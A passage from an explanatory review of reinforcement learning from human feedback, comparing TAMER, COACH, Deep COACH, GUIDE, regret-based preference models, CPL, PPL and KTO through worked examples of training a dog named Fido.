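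The arithmetic is simple. Suppose TAMER's estimates, with both objects in view, are 1.0 for "stay" and 0.6 for "forward". The trainer is satisfied and now gives only 0.2 for staying. With a step size of 0.5, TAMER's new estimate is

old estimate + 0.5 × (praise − old estimate).

The version of COACH used on the robot instead adds 0.5 × praise to its preference for the action. Both algorithms start from the same numbers in the table.

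| | TAMER's estimate for "stay" | COACH's preference for "stay" | "Forward", for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After one praise of 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| After two | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

After the first praise, TAMER's estimates for the two actions are equal, and after the second it switches to "forward". Each praise moves the estimate for staying towards 0.2, so it acts as a punishment whenever the estimate is higher than that. COACH measures praise from zero, so even faint praise makes the robot more likely to stay. A label learner also avoids this problem, because it counts faint praise as one more "right".

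The trainer can correct this by scolding the move. One signal of −1 takes "forward" from 0.6 to −0.2, and the robot stays again. But the robot learned to move forward in its lesson with the cylinder. The two situations share image features, so the scolding would also weaken the approach to the cylinder, which the trainer would have to teach again. This may be partly why TAMER needed repeated lessons on things it had already learned.

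How often this would happen with ordinary trainers depends on how they taper their praise. Fading praise does harm only if it falls below the reward the agent expects for some other action. In Ho and colleagues' longer experiment, the average reward for a correct step was still about 0.43 after twelve days, on a scale where treats were 1. A TAMER agent trained that way would keep to the route unless it had learned to expect more than 0.43 for a wrong step. Trainers would have scolded the agent for most wrong steps, but those who rewarded any step on the path could have taught it to expect that much for some of them.

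TAMER ignores silence, so a trainer who stops giving feedback altogether does no harm, and tapering off gradually is riskier than stopping abruptly. This may explain why TAMER's earlier results looked good. Knox and Stone reported in 2009 that TAMER, unlike other methods that learn a value or reward function, clearly did not unlearn in Tetris. They based this on training by one of them, because most of the volunteers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, which left their agents with a fixed policy.

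### Early praise for a stopgap

Adding up praise helps prevent a good action from being unlearned, but it does the same for an action that is no longer useful. Suppose Fido's owner praises him five times for taking the detour because he has just stopped trampling the garden. Once Fido is ready for the direct path, the owner starts scolding him for the detour.

With C = 0.8 and one correct action per tile, Advise multiplies the detour's weight by four for each praise and divides it by four for each scolding. After five praises the detour has a weight of 1,024 and the other two steps have a weight of 1 each, so the feedback policy chooses the detour with probability 0.998.

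| Scoldings after the five praises | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.11 |

It takes five scoldings to return the dog to where it started. Praise for the direct path would help as much as a scolding for the detour, but the dog rarely tries the direct path while the detour's weight is so high. Another value of C above 0.5 would change how strongly the dog prefers the detour, but not the number of scoldings needed to cancel the praise. An owner who had praised the detour forty times would need forty scoldings, so the more thoroughly the owner teaches the first stage, the harder it is to teach the second.

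TAMER recovers much faster. With a step size of 0.5, five praises of +1 raise its estimate for the detour to 0.97, and a single scolding of −1 brings it to just below zero. This error correction lets TAMER drop a stopgap quickly, but it also makes TAMER forget a good action under faint praise. Weighting recent feedback more heavily, as Knox and Stone (2014) recommend in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reduces the problem of outdated praise but can also make the agent unlearn good actions.

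COACH still faces some of this trade-off, since its preferences are also running totals. It depends on the trainer to limit the total by praising the detour less as the dog adopts it. If the trainer keeps praising at full strength, later scoldings have to undo the accumulated total.

Another remedy is to compare only feedback given at about the same time. As the dog goes from always trampling to always taking the direct path, the advantages of the direct path and the detour at the starting tile both fall by 2. The gap between them stays at 1, because both advantages subtract the same V. A learner that ranks actions this way gets the right order in both periods.

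Ji and Chen use a version of this idea. They compare every pair among ten consecutive responses, which cover five seconds of training, and treat a pair as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. A network then learns a reward that agrees with these comparisons and continues training the agent after the person has left. With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the method beat GUIDE, which trains a network to predict the feedback scores directly, in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Removing the five-second limit noticeably reduced performance in the top group.

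This suggests that feedback is more consistent over seconds than over a whole session, whatever causes the drift. But the cancellation is exact only when both actions start from the same state. Two clips five seconds apart may show different places, where the agent's usual behaviour has different values, so comparing them can still lead to mistaking advantage for reward.

### Agents that put off finishing

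Unlike the other two faults, cycling does not require the trainer to change. A TAMER agent that predicts 1.0 for staying may leave when it gets faint praise of 0.2, but a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would value receiving 0.2 forever at 20 and might stay for good.

One remedy is to make the agent discount future reward heavily. Knox and Stone found that earlier systems had already done this, apparently without recognising the pattern. Programmers usually set the discount factor to at least 0.9 when a programmed rule supplies the reward, but Cobot used 0.7 and the robot in Sophie's Kitchen used 0.75. Knox and Stone tested the effect with people training a simulated robot in a maze of 30 tiles, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Performance was best at low discount factors and collapsed as the factor approached 1. Poor planning could not explain this, because their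 algorithm learned a model of the trainer's feedback and recalculated its plan about 40 times per step. They also found that 86.6% of trainers had created a positive reward cycle.

An agent that maximizes only its next feedback signal can learn which step to take on each tile, but it cannot learn that the goal itself is what matters, so the trainer has to guide every step.

Knox and Stone therefore tried removing the end of the task while still letting later feedback count towards the agent's plans. They sent the agent back to the start as soon as it reached the goal. Suppose Fido gets a treat for every correct step and goes straight back to the start whenever he reaches the house, so he no longer loses anything by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking home over and over is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, while pacing earns a treat only every second step and is worth about 50.

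In this version of the maze, performance was generally high for every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone reported that the agents trained with a factor of 0.99 were the first to learn successfully from human reward while looking far ahead. Some evidence also suggested that agents with high discount factors learned where the goal was, which would help them find a new route if the old one were blocked. But the remedy worked less well for agents that, like Q-learning agents, mostly updated their plans near their current position. It also cannot help if the trainer rewards every step on the path, because the agent then earns as much by moving back and forth as by going to the goal.

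Making the task continuous does nothing about tapering, because the agent still treats the trainer's signals as samples of a fixed reward. Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't help with tapering either. It removes the agent's reason to go in circles, but the agent then chooses actions as TAMER does, based on the feedback it expects next, so it can still abandon the right action when praise fades.

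## 2019 to 2026: deep networks trained on live feedback that drifts

The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained with COACH worked from a few colour features that a programmer had picked. A deep neural network can learn from the raw image instead, which helps when nobody knows the right features in advance. But such a network has many thousands of adjustable numbers, and a trainer may send it only a hundred signals in a session. Experience replay gets more out of each signal by storing it with the situation and action it referred to, and training the network on it repeatedly.

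Replay suits an ordinary reward because the points for reaching the house are always worth the same. But a comment on progress goes out of date. If Fido's owner praised the detour when Fido was still trampling the garden but now scolds him for the same step, replay will keep training the network on the old praise. The original COACH avoids this by using each signal once, when it arrives.

### How Deep COACH reuses a signal

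Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to train an agent in the video game Minecraft from images and live feedback alone. The agent receives a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its policy is a network that turns the image into a probability for each action. The method works as follows:

1. Before the trainer arrives, an agent moves at random and collects 10,000 images. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress each image into 100 numbers and to rebuild the image from them. The compressing half becomes the front of the policy network, and the program freezes it, so feedback changes only the small layers behind it.
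2. During training, the program records each action with its image and the probability that the policy gave it at the time. When the trainer sends +1 or −1, the program stores up to ten of the latest actions as a window, with the signal attached.
3. At every time step, the program draws 16 stored windows at random and computes a COACH update for each. An eligibility trace with λ = 0.35 gives the last action in the window full credit, the one before it about a third and the one before that about an eighth.
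4. The program multiplies each action's contribution by π_now(s, a) / π_then(s, a), its probability under the current policy divided by its recorded probability. An action that the agent is now half as likely to choose counts half as much.
5. The program averages the 16 updates, adds a push towards a more even policy, and changes the network.

The push in the last step is called entropy regularization. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Arumugam and colleagues wanted trainers to see their corrections take effect quickly, because a trainer who sees no change will give up. A more even policy helps because COACH's updates barely change a policy that puts almost all its probability on one action.

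The push is strong, with a weight of 1.5 against signals of size 1. If Fido drew his steps at random from a policy trained this way with exact advantage feedback, he would choose the direct path from the starting tile with a probability of only 0.56, the detour with 0.29 and the garden with 0.15. Deep COACH's agent always takes the most probable action, which hides this randomness from the trainer. The researchers chose this because trainers find it hard to judge an agent that switches between actions at random.

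Replaying stored praise also counteracts entropy regularization, which keeps pushing the policy towards equal action probabilities when the trainer goes quiet. Without replay, the agent would slowly lose what it had learned. Deep COACH can therefore cope with a satisfied trainer's silence, but only by relying on judgements of earlier policies.

### What the replay correction leaves out

The correction in step 4 accounts for changes in the action's probability but not in the trainer's judgement. Suppose Fido first took the detour when the network gave it a probability of 0.4, and his owner praised him with +1. The network now gives the detour 0.2, and Fido takes the direct path every time. Replay multiplies the old praise by 0.2 / 0.4, so it still counts as +0.5, although the owner would now give the detour −1. Because a ratio of probabilities is never negative, the correction can weaken outdated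 praise but cannot change its sign.

The correction would make some outdated judgements harmless if the agent actually drew its actions at random with the recorded probabilities. On average, the stored actions would then carry the same weight as if the current policy had chosen them, although their feedback would still reflect the old standard. At a single tile, an old standard shifts the feedback for every action by the same amount, and COACH's updates cancel that shift.

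Deep COACH breaks this condition by always taking the most probable action, as Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge. If Fido takes only the detour for a while, the stored windows from that period contain no other first step to balance the praise. The cancellation also fails when Fido's later habits change. The first step up was worth 2 when he then cut the corner through the garden, and is worth 3 now that he stays on the path, so old feedback on it is too low. Old feedback on the detour is still right.

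Replay also favours the oldest signals, because they have been in the store longest. Deep COACH never discards a window, so if a trainer sent 100 signals evenly spaced over 500 time steps, it would replay the first more than 200 times, the fiftieth about 57 times and the last about once.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a similar problem, in which a program calculates extra rewards with a changing formula. If the program stores each reward as the agent first received it, the record is accurate, but the agent trains on a mixture of rewards from different periods. If it recalculates all the rewards with the latest formula, they are consistent until the formula changes again. The survey suggests holding the formula fixed for a period of training, then clearing or reweighting the stored data, which means reusing less of it. It found no controlled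 study of these trade-offs. A program that learns from a live trainer has fewer options, because it cannot recalculate a person's judgement without asking again or building a model of the person.

### Ten to fifteen minutes in a Minecraft room

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a ten-by-ten room with a block of gold in the middle. In the first task, the agent started at a random position and had to reach the gold. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Two of the researchers trained the agent, with the game slowed to a fifth of normal speed to give them time to react. They needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task.

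The researchers compared Deep COACH with the original COACH, which was given the same compressed images, and with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that predicts feedback with a neural network. In the first task, over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach the gold reliably after a few attempts, while COACH sometimes failed to reach it at all. In the second, over three trials, only Deep COACH settled into a steady patrol. Deep TAMER went round but stopped often, and COACH showed no regular pattern.

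This is encouraging evidence that advantage-style updates can work with a deep network, but it gives little indication of which part of the design mattered, because Deep COACH differs from COACH in its network, its replay and its entropy regularization. The trainers knew the algorithms, and the researchers had tuned the settings informally and left a study with ordinary trainers for later.

Deep COACH also sometimes forgot learned behavior. Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut through the middle of the room, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to a small set of replayed updates. It nearly always recovered after a few more updates, whereas Deep TAMER sometimes did not recover.

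Most of the trainers' signals were scoldings early in training, and the total fell as the agent improved. Arumugam and colleagues describe this decline as policy-dependent feedback, but a trainer who only scolds mistakes would also give less feedback as mistakes became rare. Feedback to Deep TAMER declined in the first task too. In the patrol task, however, the trainers gave more feedback when the Deep COACH agent lapsed, and then almost none once it walked correctly again. Fatigue cannot easily explain why feedback rose when the agent got worse. However, the trainers were two researchers who wanted their agent to succeed, which made them unusually attentive.

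### When treating feedback as a fixed reward works

Unlike Deep COACH, *GUIDE* adds the trainer's score directly to the game's reward and uses a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximize the sum. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the trainer's score from the situation and action, so that it can later replace the trainer. Like TAMER, *GUIDE* assumes that scores follow a fixed function H(s, a), even though the paper notes that people's criteria often change during training.

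The trainer hovers a mouse over a scale, and the program reads a score from −1 to 1 at every decision. Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks or algorithms each trained agents in three games. In bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In the treasure hunt, it searched a maze it could only partly see. In hide and seek, it chased an opponent through a similar maze. According to the paper, people gave feedback for ten minutes, and then the prediction network supplied it for another ten.

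In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same algorithm's when it learned from the game's reward alone, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's final level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all methods did about equally well. Early in training, GUIDE's agents explored the maze faster than agents without a trainer, but the difference disappeared by the end.

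The result is a success for treating feedback as reward, achieved with ordinary trainers and far more of them than in most such studies. But the experiment does not test that interpretation cleanly, because the Deep TAMER agent learned from feedback alone while GUIDE's agent also received the game's reward, and the study did not include COACH.

Several features of the games probably protected GUIDE from the problems that come from using feedback as reward. In the maze games, the agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 10 for catching the target. A trainer could give at most +1 per step, so if the program added the numbers unscaled, the total for an ordinary step could not exceed zero, and the agent could not build up positive reward by moving in loops. Each attempt also lasted at most 15 seconds, and a bowling game always had ten rolls, so the agent could not prolong play to collect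 more praise.

Changes in the trainer's standard do less damage under these conditions. If a trainer becomes stricter about everything, each step loses roughly the same amount, which mainly changes how much the agent gains by finishing early. The 10 points for the target stay the same. Griffith and colleagues defended policy shaping the same way, arguing that a task reward can correct outdated advice.

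### Comparing clips from the same five seconds

A prediction network fitted to raw scores still averages the trainers' early and late standards. Ji and Chen replaced this fitting step with their five-second comparisons, using the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers, and did not change the live phase.

Suppose a trainer always prefers a clip of the agent searching a new corridor to one of it standing still, by 0.4 points, but becomes 0.6 points stricter over a ten-minute session. The clips score 0.5 and 0.1 at the start, and −0.1 and −0.5 at the end. Comparing clips across the whole session can rank them in the wrong order, because standing still at the start (0.1) scores higher than searching at the end (−0.1). Within five seconds, the trainer's standard moves by only 0.005, a twentieth of the margin for ties, so comparing clips from that window ranks them correctly.

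The network then learns a reward, r, for each clip. It assumes that the trainer prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

and adjusts r to fit the comparisons. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so the trainer's general strictness drops out. The general level of the learned reward is arbitrary for the same reason, which could matter in a task that the agent can end early.

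The window discards information. At two responses a second, a ten-minute session contains 1,200 responses and about 719,000 possible pairs. A ten-response window keeps only about 10,800 of these, or 1.5%. Even so, each response takes part in up to 18 comparisons, so the network gets more training examples than it would from the raw scores.

Windows help only if the trainer's overall level of feedback changes while the order of preference stays the same. Ji and Chen suspect a shift from rewarding exploration to penalizing it, which could change the order too. A clip of exploration would then be preferred in early comparisons but not in later ones, and the network would have to average the two.

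To support their account of drift, the researchers also looked for pairs of similar clips that one trainer had judged at least 100 time steps apart. They found eight pairs in each game, and in many of them the two clips looked nearly identical but received very different scores. Like the coloured maps, these pairs do not show whether later scores were lower, and the researchers did not compare them with similar clips judged close together.

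Different causes of drift may also operate together. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, propose describing each signal as dependent on the state of the interface, the agent and the person, including the person's knowledge and tiredness. TAMER's H(s, a) leaves out all of this, and COACH adds only the agent's policy. Comparing neighbouring responses works whatever made the trainer stricter, because a slow change in level cancels out whether it comes from the agent's progress or the trainer's boredom. For the same reason, Ji and Chen's results cannot show which cause was at work.

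### Fifty trainers vote

Windows cannot correct a trainer's careless scores, so Ji and Chen's second version combines feedback from different people. Each of the 50 reward networks compares pairs of clips from everyone's sessions, and the share of networks that score a clip higher becomes its new label. When the networks split almost evenly, the label is near one half, so the final reward network treats the pair as uncertain.

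Voting gave the best results in all three games, both with all 50 trainers and with the 15 who had scored highest on cognitive tests. In the two maze games, it also beat an expert-designed reward, based on distance and explored area, that *GUIDE* had treated as a practical upper limit. In these games, training continued for 50 minutes after the trainers left, much longer than in the original study.

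A simpler method, which pooled everyone's comparisons to train one network, did better than voting in bowling but worse in the maze games. Ji and Chen think pooling mixes contradictory labels from different people. Voting averages out mistakes that people make independently, but it would not remove a habit everyone shares, such as raising the standard as the agent improves, so the windows have to deal with that first.

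The 15 people with the lowest cognitive scores supplied 29% to 30% of the winning votes in each game, about their share of the group, so their networks matched the majority about as often as anyone else's. *GUIDE* had reported that people with higher scores trained better agents, but the strength of that link is unclear because the paper printed a correlation of 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

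### How a 2026 survey classifies these methods

The August 2026 survey that discusses replay also classifies methods by what they do to the task reward. It puts TAMER and Deep TAMER under reward replacement because the agent pursues predicted human feedback instead of a task reward. It puts COACH and policy shaping under "reward-adjacent guidance" because COACH acts on the policy's gradient and policy shaping on the policy itself. It counts none of the four as reward shaping in the strict sense, which requires adding something to the task reward.

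The survey also grades theoretical support. It cites a proof that COACH converges to a local optimum, but only experiments for the other three. The categories come from a single author's preprint and group methods by where feedback enters the algorithm. COACH and policy shaping therefore share a category, although they differ on whether feedback on an action should change as the agent learns.

GUIDE adds live human feedback to a task reward, which it calls interactive reward shaping. None of the methods that the survey classifies does this. The survey's guarantees for reward shaping do not cover GUIDE, because they require the extra rewards to have a special form that raw human scores do not have.

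For a project with a live trainer, the survey recommends treating feedback as advice about the policy and letting its influence fade, rather than modelling it directly as reward. This makes sense when the trainer is the agent's only source of guidance. GUIDE's results suggest that modelling feedback as reward can also work when attempts are short, each step is penalised and the game gives its own reward for success.

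## 2022 to 2026: the same question for comparisons and ratings

A trainer can also watch two short clips of behaviour and say which is better. Companies have used comparisons like these to tune language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT. To learn from them, an algorithm has to assume something about how people choose, and most assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent earns more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people prefer the clip in which the agent makes better decisions.

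### Reward collected or decisions made

Both models give each clip a total, S, and turn the totals into a probability with the same formula that Ji and Chen applied to learned rewards. If the totals are equal, people are equally likely to choose either clip. As the gap grows, they become more likely to choose the clip with the higher total.

In the usual model, S is the clip's partial return, the sum of the task rewards in it. In the rival model, S is the clip's regret with a minus sign. Regret adds up how much each step lost compared with the best step available:

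regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summing over the steps in the clip.

The stars mean that the agent behaves optimally from then on. Each term is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), with its sign reversed.

Suppose Fido's owner compares two clips. In the first, Fido takes two steps up the path, and in the second, he takes one step up and one step back. Each clip loses one point in step penalties, so the partial return model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 1 because Fido loses a point and ends up where he started. The regret model predicts that the owner will choose the first clip 73% of the time.

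The partial return model can rank a clip higher when it is heading for disaster. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The model ranks the first car higher because it has lost no points so far. The model also rewards luck, as it gives a high score to buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task that involves no chance.

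Choices based on partial return can also fail to show which policy is best. Suppose we add a point to the reward for every step in the yard, so that each step on the path earns half a point. Fido should now stay out walking forever. But clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so an owner who follows partial return would make the same choices as before, and Fido could not learn from any number of them whether to go home. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited set of choices always identifies the best policies if the choices are based on regret, but may not if they are based on partial return.

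### Fifty people judge a delivery van

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to see how people choose between clips of a van driving on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost one or two points for each step, depending on the road surface, and a cell could also hold a coin worth one point or a roadblock that took one away. The workers learned these values as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

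| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Typical probability given to people's actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts the published errors into probabilities. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. This was partly because the researchers had designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best route.

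A second test did not depend on the exact formula. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). Their preferences therefore depended on more than the rewards inside the clip.

The researchers also learned a reward function from the choices under each model and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With 181 or more, both always produced one, though the regret model's policy was nearly always slightly better. The setup favored the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. On the first batch alone, the partial return model had produced policies worse than driving at random.

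The study is good evidence that people consider where an action leads. But because the workers saw the pairs in random order and never followed one van as it learned, it cannot show whether people compare the action with the best one possible or with what the agent usually does. How people choose may also depend on how researchers ask. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that steer people towards whichever preference model the algorithm assumes.

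### What happens when an advantage passes for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but a program assumes they choose by partial return. The program fits a number to every state and action so that the totals for the clips predict people's choices. The regret model uses the same formula with optimal advantages in place of rewards, so the numbers that fit regret-based choices are optimal advantages, although the programmer calls them rewards.

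At Fido's starting tile, these numbers would be 0 for the step up, −1 for the detour and −2 for the garden. Later correct steps also score 0, and a step back along the path scores −1. If the numbers are exact, an agent can safely maximize their sum. The best action in every state scores 0 and worse actions score less, so no walk can total more than 0, and only the best walks reach it. This holds for any discount factor. The numbers also speed up learning, because Fido discovers at the first step that the detour is a mistake. In tests on 100 small tasks, Q-learning agents learned faster from optimal advantages than from the true reward.

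Errors in the estimates cause trouble. As with Ji and Chen's learned rewards, choices between clips of equal length do not determine the overall level of the numbers. If the program learns numbers that are 0.6 too high, a step forward scores 0.6 and a step back scores −0.4, so Fido gains 0.2 on every lap of pacing. Without discounting, an agent that maximizes the total will never enter the house. This is a positive reward cycle, although nothing in the owner's choices encouraged it. If the numbers are too low, every loop loses points and the agent hurries to end the task, which is wrong if its job is to keep patrolling.

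Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid tasks with simulated trainers who followed the regret model exactly. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that maximized the sum of the learned numbers with one that took the action with the highest number. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of these, based on whether the highest-scoring loop gained or lost points and whether the best policy ended the task.

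The simplest fix is for the agent to ignore the future and always take the action with the highest number. A constant error doesn't change that choice, because 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4 rank Fido's first steps in the same order as 0, −1 and −2. Setting the discount factor to zero has the same effect. TAMER also ignored the future, but it still unlearned because the praise it tried to predict kept fading. Ignoring the future works here because optimal advantages stay the same while the agent learns.

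Another repair adds imaginary steps worth 0 points after a task ends, so that the comparisons show what finishing is worth. This moved the best number in each state closer to 0 but did not fully remove the error. The preprint's main text reports a benefit for agents that treated the numbers as rewards, but a figure caption reports it for the others. The main text is more plausible, since a constant error harms only agents that add the numbers up.

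This account would also justify a common practice in tuning language models. Developers often treat each reply as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, even though a conversation continues over many turns. If the learned number is a reward, ignoring later turns needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues could not find one. If it is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for later turns. The program runs the same way under either interpretation, so its success cannot show which is right.

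### Comparing with the best dog or with the usual dog

The advantage in COACH changes as the agent learns, but optimal advantage stays fixed and is never positive. Fido's detour has an optimal advantage of −1 whether he usually tramples the garden or usually walks straight home. Regret therefore works like a right-or-wrong label that also measures how bad each mistake is.

Regret alone therefore cannot explain why people in the 2017 experiment praised a dog for taking a detour after it had been trampling the garden. But comparisons do not always reveal the difference between the two kinds of advantage. If both clips show a first step from the same tile and Fido behaves perfectly afterwards, the two advantages differ by the same amount for each clip, so the owner makes the same choice under either.

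The owner's standard can change which clip they prefer when the clips start from different places. Suppose Fido always tramples the garden at the starting tile but reliably makes the right move next to the house. One clip shows him trying the detour, and the other shows his usual correct step. An owner who compares him with his usual behaviour prefers the detour, which scores +1 to the correct step's 0. An owner who compares him with the best possible dog prefers the correct step, which scores 0 to the detour's −1.

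### Learning a policy straight from the comparisons

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, adopted the regret model and removed the intermediate reward function. Their method, CPL, uses a version of reinforcement learning that also gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. A setting, α, controls the size of the bonus. In this version, the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

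A*(s, a) = α log π*(s, a).

CPL can therefore score a clip by adding up α log π(s, a) over its steps, with later steps discounted, and adjust the policy until the scores predict people's choices. Suppose α = 1 and Fido's current policy at the starting tile is 0.7 for up, 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right. For one-step clips, CPL predicts that the owner prefers "up" to "left" with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78. Each time the owner chooses "up", training raises that probability. The constant error cannot arise, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

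Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited choices from people who follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. To avoid these, CPL gives the rejected clip less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

CPL's experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program trained to succeed every time chose between clips by estimated regret, which is how CPL assumes people choose. When the robot learned from exact positions, with one choice for every two clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. From camera images, it did about as well as P-IQL, which learns a reward from the choices and then runs reinforcement learning on it. CPL took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5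 for P-IQL.

CPL's results with real human choices were mixed. It was tested on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 choices. On one it scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two reward-based methods, but on another it scored 48, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the low score arose because a single person had judged the clips by rules planned in advance, so the choices may not have followed regret. This is possible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

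### Who made the clip

Suppose Fido steps up in two clips, then continues along the path in one and cuts the corner through the garden in the other. The owner prefers the clip where he stays on the path. A learner that assumes the dog acted optimally in both clips has to attribute the difference to randomness in the yard. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to CPL in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. Their method, PPL, records the policy that produced each clip and compares what that policy would achieve with what the best policy would.

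The table shows how Fido's step up from the starting tile is judged by three standards. Q and V depend on Fido's own habits, while Q* and V* assume a dog that always acts optimally.

| Fido's habits | CPL: Q* − V* | PPL: Q − V* | COACH: Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has always trampled at the start, but walks home correctly after stepping up | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Always steps up, then cuts the corner | 0 | −1 | 0 |
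| Always takes the direct path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cho and colleagues use the word "regret" only for the PPL standard, which can confuse readers of the earlier papers. PPL's score depends on the policy that made the clip but can never be positive, so an improving dog loses fewer points but never earns praise.

PPL calculates the score as

α × [log π*(s, a) − D],

where D measures how far the recorded policy departs from the best one in the states that follow. The learner replaces π* with its current estimate and adjusts it to predict the choices. If the program does not look ahead, D disappears and PPL becomes CPL. Recording the policy is easy when the program trains its own agent. For old data whose policy nobody recorded, Cho and colleagues pretend that the agent would always have taken the action seen in the clip.

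They reran the robot-arm tasks, again with simulated trainers. Some datasets came from a single kind of policy, and others mixed policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. These are average success rates over the six tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Clips used for training | Imitating preferred clips | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of policy, every pair compared | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
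| One kind of policy, one choice per clip | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, every pair compared | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, one choice per clip | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 tests, and its average lead was larger when the policies were mixed, as the theory predicts. Assuming that the agent always repeated its recorded actions reduced performance only slightly with one kind of policy and much more with mixed policies. Both findings support recording the policy.

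The size of PPL's lead is less convincing. In this rerun, CPL did worse than plain imitation in 21 of 24 tests, although the original CPL paper reported much stronger results. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated choices may be noisier than the original ones, so part of PPL's lead may come from how CPL handles noise. Against P-IQL, PPL won only 14 of 24 tests.

*SP3O* (2026) also scores clips by the value of the policy under evaluation. It argues that judging value is easier for people than judging regret, because they only need to understand the outcomes of that policy. Neither method's score includes the agent's average, V, so neither would give a poor agent credit for an improvement.

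### A moving reference point for language models

When people compare two replies to the same prompt, each reply is a one-step clip starting in the same state, so V cancels. Hejna and colleagues show that CPL then reduces to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way of tuning language models directly from comparisons.

Ratings of single replies need a baseline again, because an approving rating must mean "better than something". Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), learns from replies that people have marked desirable or undesirable. It takes its baseline from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In the theory's standard form, a loss feels 2.25 times as strong as an equal gain.

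The method gives each reply an implied reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the current model's probability of writing it and a fixed starting version's probability. The reference point is the average implied reward of the replies the current model would write. If the model has become twice as likely to give an answer, that answer's implied reward is 0.69. If the average is 0.2, the answer counts as a gain of 0.49. If tuning later raises the average to 0.9 and the answer's implied reward stays the same, the answer counts as a loss of 0.21.

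In a one-step task, an action's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. But the KTO algorithm changes its baseline, while the human mark stays the same. KTO also estimates its baseline crudely. According to *SLIME* (2026), implementations estimate it from answers paired with the wrong prompts in the same training batch.

With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though it used only the marks. This shows that the method works, but it is weak evidence about how people judge replies, because Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that people compare a reply with all the others the model could give and did not test this on raters. They also found that scores of +1 and −1, used with another standard algorithm, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model.

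Other researchers also favour a fixed baseline for language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will turn out and comparing that outcome with the best alternative, which is regret in the sense used by Hejna and colleagues.

### Voters who became harder to please

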